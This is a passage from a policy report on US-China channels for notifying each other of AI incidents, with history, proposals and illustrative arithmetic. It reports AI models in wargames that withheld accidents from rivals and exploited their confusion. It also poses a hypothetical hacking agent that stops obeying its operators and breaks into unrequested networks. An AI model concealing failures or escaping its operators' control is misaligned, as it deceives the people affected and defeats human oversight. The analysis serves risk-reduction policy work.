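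Doubt about who was responsible may protect the responsible state less than it expects. In another article, Sukin and Hedgecock argue that deniable attacks make retaliation more likely but less severe. If they are right, a state that conceals an accident runs a higher risk of limited retaliation from a victim that has never heard its explanation.

### Blaming the machine

A government that blames an AI system for an incident admits the act but denies intending it. Its rival may not believe this, and may be just as angry even if it does. Researchers have studied how such claims affect anger more than whether rivals believe them.

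*Who's to Blame?* (Meier, Wylie and Laham, 2025) reports three studies of how people assign blame when humans and autonomous machines act together. Participants blamed a machine for breaking a norm about as much as they blamed a human. In the third study, blaming either the human or the machine reduced the blame they put on the other. This suggests that a government could shift some blame from its commanders to a faulty weapon, provided people accept that it acted autonomously. But participants were not judging a hostile state, and a rival might decide that the real offence was sending the weapon to sea.

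Studies of military AI mostly ask people about weapons on their own side. In *The political viability of AI on the battlefield*, Zwald, Kennedy and Ozer (2025) asked Americans how much they blame drone operators when a mistake kills civilians, and varied how autonomous the system was. Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues, in *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, surveyed people in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China, and found that information about the risk of hitting the wrong target affected support for autonomous weapons similarly in all four countries. Chinese and American citizens therefore seem to share some concern about machine error, which may help a government that has to explain such an error to them. But they might not believe a rival that used machine error as an excuse.

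No published experiment seems to test this directly. Researchers could do so by reusing the misfire from Lamparth's simulation and asking officials to play the Chinese government. Some teams would hear nothing from Washington, some would get a prompt notice that the weapon had malfunctioned, and others would get both the notice and the weapon's records. Comparing the alert levels the teams ordered would show whether the notice helped and how much the records added.

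Until somebody runs such an experiment, simple arithmetic can show when China should believe a claim of malfunction. Suppose that in 1,000 encounters like the one near Taiwan, China would expect American commanders to order an attack 20 times. In the other 980, the AI system opens fire whenever it misjudges a threat. Suppose also that Washington would claim a malfunction after any attack, so the claim is no evidence either way. These numbers are invented, but the error rates below fall within the ranges that Lamparth's teams were given.

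| | Less accurate weapon | More accurate weapon |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of misjudging a threat | 20% | 2% |
| Accidental attacks | 196 | about 20 |
| Deliberate attacks | 20 | 20 |
| Share of attacks that are accidents | about 91% | about 50% |

The more accurate weapon causes a tenth as many accidents, but when it does fire by mistake, China has only an even chance of being right if it believes the American explanation. With the less accurate weapon, the explanation is easy to believe, but the decision to use the weapon is hard to defend. Improving a military AI system therefore makes other evidence of an accident more valuable, such as records that the rival can examine or an immediate order to switch off every system of the same type. Describing weaknesses in advance, as Shoker and colleagues suggest, would also help, because a rival needs a credible estimate of the error rate to judge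 the explanation.

A government's claim that an action was accidental also becomes less credible with repetition. Payne's games averaged more than two accident turns each, and a rival that had heard one apology might have regarded the next as a tactic. If a state's AI system fails twice in a week, the state will need to support its second notice with much stronger evidence than its first.

### From players to governments

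These experiments are small. Payne acknowledges that 21 games can reveal major patterns but are too few to establish all of them with statistical confidence. Lamparth's 48 teams are a large sample for a wargame, but most of the players saw the crisis from an American perspective, so an American team's willingness to apologise would be poor evidence about what Chinese officers would accept.

Invented stakes are a more serious problem. Reddie, Booth and colleagues (2023), in *Wargames as Data*, point out that people who answer surveys face almost no consequences and often describe their ideals instead of what they would do. Wargames involve players more deeply, but many use a scripted opponent, so the players' choices cannot change what happens next. Players' background knowledge can also distort the results. In one of the researchers' own games, players treated a large unnamed country at the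 top of the map as Russia. A player who assumes the other side is Russia, or who has read about China for years, may judge an accident by that country's reputation before looking at the evidence.

The models in Payne's games did not disclose accidents, but this is weak evidence about how human leaders would behave. Leaders have more to fear from a war and have sometimes admitted mistakes, as India did in 2022. At least one side used nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, although no government has used one in war since 1945. The models also never chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when they were losing.

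The results are more relevant to governments that ask AI systems for advice. In *Shall we play a game?* (2026), a summary of the study, Payne writes that nobody is handing nuclear codes to ChatGPT, but that models are starting to support human strategists. An official might ask such a system whether to tell a rival about a failed weapon. If the system treats the rival's confusion as an advantage, as Claude and Gemini sometimes did, it may advise against telling the rival. If the official asks it to interpret a strange move by the rival, it might confidently attribute the move to hostile intent.

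A government could test its own system for these tendencies before relying on it. The test would need more realistic rules than Payne's, with messages that arrive immediately and a war that both sides lose. It would also need to vary the circumstances, including the time allowed for a decision. In Payne's games, GPT-5.2 typically went no further than moving nuclear weapons forward when there was no deadline, but threatened the rival's cities when there was one. A system that recommends a prompt explanation in a calm exercise may recommend something else when told that the president must decide within ten minutes.

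## The US-China channel for AI incidents

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for telling each other when an AI system has failed. Such a notice can calm a rival only if someone on the other side receives it. By the end of November neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel, which incidents would call for a message, or whether anyone had sent one.

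### One sentence in each of two statements

The agreement grew out of Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026. According to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), China's foreign ministry announced afterwards that the two leaders wanted their governments to hold talks on AI. Elmgren and Koh note that Bessent expected talks to start within four to eight weeks on a "protocol" to keep powerful models from non-state actors. The talks took longer to arrange. On 3 September, Xiao (2026) wrote in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* that the two leading AI powers had still held no official dialogue for more than two years.

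On 20 September, after a weekend of talks with He Lifeng in New York, Bessent told reporters that the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. ABC News' *Bessent: US proposes AI incident alert system in talks with China* (2026) adds that Chinese state media mentioned only issues "relating to AI". *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Beijing had not yet said whether it accepted, and that the negotiators had kept American controls on chip exports out of the discussion.

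Xi's visit to Washington ended on 25 September. That day Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) wrote in *Before the first AI crisis* that the summit had finished without a formal AI agreement. Late that evening the White House published a fact sheet that mentioned the channel, and China's foreign ministry published its own list of results on 26 September. The two governments have published no joint text. The table compares the American wording, as quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, with the Chinese wording in the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026).

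| | White House | Chinese foreign ministry |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | AI Dialogue |
| Their status | the two countries "established" them | the two sides agree on establishing them |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Subject of the channel | "SI incidents" | "AI incidents" |

The names differ mostly because Trump dislikes the word "artificial". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that, according to the White House, both leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence", but the Chinese statement kept the usual term. The American label could still cause trouble, because an official ordered to report "SI incidents" might think only of the most powerful models and overlook a failure in much simpler software, such as the software that steers a cheap drone, even though that failure could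 start a fight.

Neither statement defines an incident, names an office, makes reporting compulsory or sets a deadline for it. The Chinese statement adds that the two militaries will conclude a separate memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". It does not specify which of the two arrangements would cover a malfunctioning military AI system.

Bessent gave a little more detail in a New York speech on 10 November, saying the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" and that he expected the two sides to compare how they test advanced models before release. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he described the channel as a direct one for "serious incidents" and warned against illusions about the two countries' differences. Two days later, EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct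 Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) described the channel as still under development.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Afterwards Bessent announced an understanding about military AI. He said in one sentence both that humans should take part in "any military decisions" made with AI and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions" (Reuters, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Voice of America noted that no written statement from the meeting included the understanding, and Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, pointed out that neither side had explained how it would work.

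The ambiguity could affect how states use the incident channel. If the understanding requires humans to take part in every military decision, a state whose drone fires by itself has broken its promise, and reporting the incident honestly would mean admitting that. The state could explain the accident more freely if the understanding covered only major operations.

It is unclear whether the AI dialogue itself met in November. On November 24, a photo caption in Caixin, a Chinese news outlet, still described the next session as due that month. Trump and Xi are expected to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami, where they could settle the details.

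### Trade officials in charge

US and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 for an earlier attempt at an AI dialogue, and later that year Biden and Xi affirmed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* reports that the Geneva channel did not continue after the change of administration in Washington.

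The White House and the State Department sent technical experts to the Geneva talks, while China sent diplomats and political officials, according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*. Geopolitechs argues in *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* that Beijing saw the talks partly as a way to steady the whole relationship, as earlier climate talks had done, whereas Washington treated them as specialised work on managing risk. If an incident channel were staffed the same way, an engineer's technical questions, such as which servers to disconnect, would go to a diplomat who would have to refer them to someone else.

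In 2026 trade negotiators took over the subject. China's commerce ministry said the New York talks, held under the two countries' mechanism for economic and trade consultations, included the "first dialogue" on AI (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). This is why both September statements refer to a "next" exchange. According to Fudan University, the move was practical because the trade teams already meet often and their channel has been fairly stable.

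Bessent and He Lifeng also have direct access to their leaders, which helps in setting up a channel but is less useful for running one. Trade negotiators meet by appointment, and they cannot judge whether a model that has started copying itself is dangerous. The arrangement also ties the channel to the trade dispute. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the two leaders extended their trade truce by only two months at the September summit. If the truce collapses, the officials responsible for AI warnings will also be fighting over tariffs.

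### Calls that nobody answered

American and Chinese leaders have had a hotline since the late 1990s, and their defence ministries have had a telephone link since 2008. In several crises, China chose not to use the available equipment.

Calls on the US-China hotline went unanswered during two crises, according to Elmgren and Koh. In May 1999, during NATO's air war against Yugoslavia, American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese journalists. Washington said it had mistaken the building for a military target. In April 2001, a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane near Hainan Island. The Chinese pilot died, and China held the American plane's 24 crew members for eleven days after its emergency landing.

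The American explanation of the 1999 bombing was the kind of incident notification the new channel is meant to carry, and it failed because Chinese leaders did not want to hear it. They had reasons to wait, since most Chinese people believed the bombing was deliberate and crowds were throwing stones at the American embassy in Beijing. A leader who took a friendly call that night would have seemed to accept the excuse. The Hainan dispute ended through ordinary diplomacy, after the American ambassador delivered a letter saying his government was "very sorry" for the pilot's death.

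Another problem with the defence link is that a call needs 48 hours' notice, whereas the Indian missile that flew into Pakistan in 2022 crashed seven minutes after Pakistani radar detected it. China also left the link dormant when Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in August 2022. Elmgren and Koh explain that Beijing never formally suspended the link, but made it unusable in practice by cancelling several related military talks in protest.

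In early 2023 a Chinese balloon drifted across North America for days before the Pentagon announced its presence. China's foreign ministry then expressed regret and said the balloon was a civilian airship blown off course. The United States shot it down the next day, and the Chinese defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart. American officials remained certain that it was a spy balloon, although the Pentagon later concluded that it had not collected intelligence over the country, and some officials thought the wind had diverted it. The Chinese explanation may therefore have been partly true, but it would have been easier to believe if Beijing had offered it before the Pentagon's announcement.

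Faster equipment would leave two problems with US-China hotlines unsolved. Refusing a call is an easy way to show anger because it punishes the other side without using force. Chinese strategists have also long suspected that hotlines make it safer for American ships and aircraft to operate close to China, so they see less value in a reliable line than Washington does.

Routine use might make a US-China channel for AI incidents more dependable. Russia suspended its participation in its last remaining nuclear arms control treaty with the United States in 2023, but said it would keep sending notices of missile launches under a 1988 agreement. Those notices were routine, and both sides needed them. Two governments that use a hotline only in a crisis don't develop the same habit of exchanging messages.

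### A voluntary line between civilian agencies

Elmgren and Koh's proposal is the most detailed public plan for an AI channel. They wrote it for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a research organisation, after the May summit, when the two governments had agreed to hold a dialogue on AI but had not agreed to set up an incident channel. They want a bilateral line that carries only technical facts about incidents. Using it would be voluntary, and messages would not commit either side to do anything. Officials would exchange routine messages between emergencies so that the people at each end would know the procedure and each other.

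One proposal is for the State Department, which already hosts the centre that exchanges nuclear notifications with Moscow, to run the American end. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body that tests models for the leading American developers, would supply the expertise. In China, the foreign ministry could work with the internet regulator, which approves AI models before release and has close ties to the top leadership. Technical staff could then receive messages directly instead of waiting for them to pass through the political hierarchy. The same regulator reportedly investigated DeepSeek and Moonshot over the data leak to Anthropic, so it has some experience of questioning AI companies quickly.

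Elmgren and Koh prefer that civilian agencies host the channel because they expect political shocks to disrupt military channels more easily. The record only partly supports this view. China cut off military talks in 2022, but it had also suspended the diplomat-run working group on hacking in 2014, and the civilian AI dialogue in Geneva lapsed too. A civilian host probably makes disruption less likely but doesn't rule it out.

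In a companion proposal, *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren recommend placing the channel within a standing body that has a coordinating group and several specialised subgroups. The body would agree on definitions, share information routinely, write notification procedures, and review incidents afterwards. The review is a useful addition. India and Pakistan had no such forum after the 2022 missile accident, and Pakistan learned the cause through an Indian court case two years later.

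This body would have military members, unlike the proposed civilian line, and would adapt existing defence channels to deal with AI. Its model is a 1998 agreement under which American and Chinese officers discuss encounters at sea. Those meetings have continued, with interruptions, for more than 25 years, which is encouraging, but they were among the talks that China cancelled after Pelosi's visit. The model has worked as a way of learning from past incidents, though it has been least available when relations were at their worst.

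Some Chinese experts also want a channel for AI incidents. The newsletter AI Safety in China summarises the views of one expert, who warns that other states could mistake an AI malfunction for a deliberate attack. She considers a broad cooperation framework "unrealistic" and recommends narrow steps, including joint exercises and a way to communicate about incidents.

### An incident whose cause nobody knows

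Elmgren and Koh would keep clearly hostile acts by states out of the channel. The eight-step test by Gomez and colleagues leads to almost the opposite result, since state-sponsored espionage with AI qualified at once for an international response. The results differ because Gomez and colleagues are judging whether an incident is serious enough to involve other countries, while Elmgren and Koh are judging whether two rivals can discuss it without a quarrel.

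The table uses a hypothetical case to compare how Elmgren and Koh's definition of an incident would work in practice with how the proposal by Gomez and colleagues to report a loss of developer control before anyone has confirmed damage would work. A security company in Shenzhen rents out an AI agent that breaks into customers' networks to find weaknesses. After a faulty update, the agent stops obeying its operators and starts breaking into networks that nobody asked it to test. Three hours later, the cranes stop at several American ports, some of which Volt Typhoon had hacked years before.

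| Hours | What people know | Elmgren and Koh's definition | Early trigger for loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The company cannot stop its agent | Not clearly met, since nobody has seen any danger | Met |
| 3 | American cranes stop | Unclear, since the ports do not know that AI is involved | Met, but only the company knows it |
| 9 | Investigators find an intruder that contacts servers in China | Met | Met |
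| 12 | Many American officials blame the Chinese government | Excluded if Washington attributes the attack to the state | Met |

The early trigger would allow Beijing to warn Washington three hours before the cranes stopped. Under the narrower definition, a cautious Chinese official could wait until the harm was visible, and by then the warning would sound like an excuse. However, the early trigger only works if the company tells its government immediately, and it has commercial reasons not to.

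The exclusion does the most damage at hour 12. American officials remember that in 2024 Wang Lei seemed to link the port intrusions to Taiwan, and they may think the threatened attack has begun. If attributing the incident to China closes the channel, they lose contact with the people who can explain it. The engineers in Shenzhen may know a command that shuts the agent down, and the ports need it whoever is to blame.

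Excluding accusations from the channel would be better than excluding incidents. American officials could report that cranes had stopped at a certain time and ask whether any Chinese system was involved, while diplomats dealt with blame elsewhere. Elmgren and Koh's wording allows this, since they exclude only "clearly" hostile incidents and say that the line should not be used for attribution. A US-China text could go further by using the word "unexplained", from the 1971 American-Soviet agreement.

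This rule could reveal useful information to an attacker. If China had ordered the attack, it would learn from the American question that the cranes had stopped and that Washington was still unsure. The loss is small in this case, because anyone with a satellite picture can see idle ports. It would be larger if the target were a secret military network, and a government might reasonably decide not to ask.

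The outcome also changes if the agent belongs to the Chinese army. The evidence in the ports would look the same, but the test by Gomez and colleagues excludes military AI near the start. A civilian agency in Beijing also might not know that the army had lost an agent. The military memorandum that the two governments promised in September could fill this gap if it required officers to report AI failures to their own country's civilian host as well as to the other military.

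### False notices and real weaknesses

A state that plans an attack could send a false notice of malfunction to gain a few hours, and a voluntary channel has no inspectors to check it. The recipient can protect itself by asking for something an attacker would not want to give. In the example, a working shutdown command would be much more convincing than an apology, because supplying it would let the recipient stop the attack. Where no such proof exists, the recipient should treat the notice as one piece of evidence and keep its defences ready.

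Honest notices also carry a risk, because they reveal to a rival what has broken. The sender can limit this risk by withholding the cause and describing only the effects that the other side will feel, the time, the steps it is taking and whom to contact. Chinese officials could say what the agent was doing without explaining how it escaped. The early trigger makes this risk harder to limit, because a notice sent before any damage is visible may reveal a failure that the rival would never have noticed.

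Some weaknesses are shared because companies in many countries build products on the same freely available models. If a Chinese laboratory finds that its open model can be made to attack the networks it runs on, Chinese and American users are both in danger. A warning protects both, though each government might be tempted to exploit the flaw before reporting it.

Elmgren and Koh say a major American concern is that China will demand concessions, because it has asked for something in return for joining earlier arrangements. They reply that neither side can use the channel as leverage if both fear the same accidents, and they see signs that both are coming to fear them. Claude Mythos alarmed officials in both capitals. China's national emergency plan of 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics, and Xi has spoken of the danger of "technological loss of control".

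The September talks give this argument some support, because the two sides agreed on the channel while leaving chip controls aside. But agreeing to set up a channel requires little of either government. Each could still delay naming its officials until the other eased a restriction. Keeping the channel separate from the trade talks would make such bargaining harder.

Poor domestic reporting is a more basic difficulty, because a government cannot pass on what its companies have not told it. Elmgren and Koh concede that both countries' reporting systems are underdeveloped, but argue that AI is advancing too fast for the two countries to wait for better ones.

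The earlier example of 1,000 satellite outages suggests that their argument holds only if a missing notice would not lead a rival to strike. In that example, states sent notices after 90% of accidents, so a rival that received none put the chance of an attack at 64%, which was high enough for it to strike.

If companies tell their government about only half of the accidents in time, notices will follow 45% of accidents instead of 90%. No notice will then follow 440 of the 800 accidents and 140 of the 200 attacks, so the lack of a notice should raise the suspicion of an attack to only about 24%. A rival that knows how poor the reporting is will therefore stay calm, but one that believes the reporting is good will still calculate 64% and strike.

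Opening the channel early is therefore reasonable as long as neither side claims that it covers every incident. The two governments could tell each other how quickly their companies must report incidents and what share they think they miss. They could also agree on a standard reply for when a government has received a question but doesn't yet know the answer. This would make the other side much less likely to mistake a bureaucratic delay for a sign of guilt.

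The best threshold for sending notices depends partly on how many notices it would produce. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a country has 500 AI faults a year that could affect its rival, and that five of them turn out to be serious. If officials wait for confirmed harm, they send five notices, all of them late. If they report every fault that has at least a one-in-twenty chance of becoming serious, they might send 40 notices, covering four of the five serious faults. The rival would receive three or four notices a month, most of them about faults that never become serious. A small staff could read that many, and both sides would get the regular practice that Elmgren and Koh want. If officials reported all 500 faults, the recipients would soon stop reading the notices carefully.

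### Alerts among larger groups

A bilateral channel leaves out every other country that an incident might affect. Two wider initiatives of November 2026 deal with warnings. One is the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, signed on 9 November by six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The Next Web reported that the signatories promise to share alerts about serious incidents but set no deadlines. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

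On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact" that would include disclosure of AI risks and incidents. Britain plans to pursue it through its G20 presidency in 2027. The United States and China both belong to the G20, which gives the compact an advantage over the Paris Call. But companies have signed the Paris Call, which is useful because they usually learn of an incident before any government does.

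Neither initiative specifies what must be reported as clearly as the Early Notification Convention does for nuclear accidents. They could also interfere with a private exchange between Washington and Beijing. If an American developer lost control of a model and alerted its Paris partners first, Chinese officials might hear of it from a European diplomat before Washington had used the channel. They would then wonder what Washington was hiding, when it might not have heard yet. Developers that sign such promises should therefore tell their own government at the same time as their foreign partners, and the government should be ready to pass the warning to Beijing within minutes.
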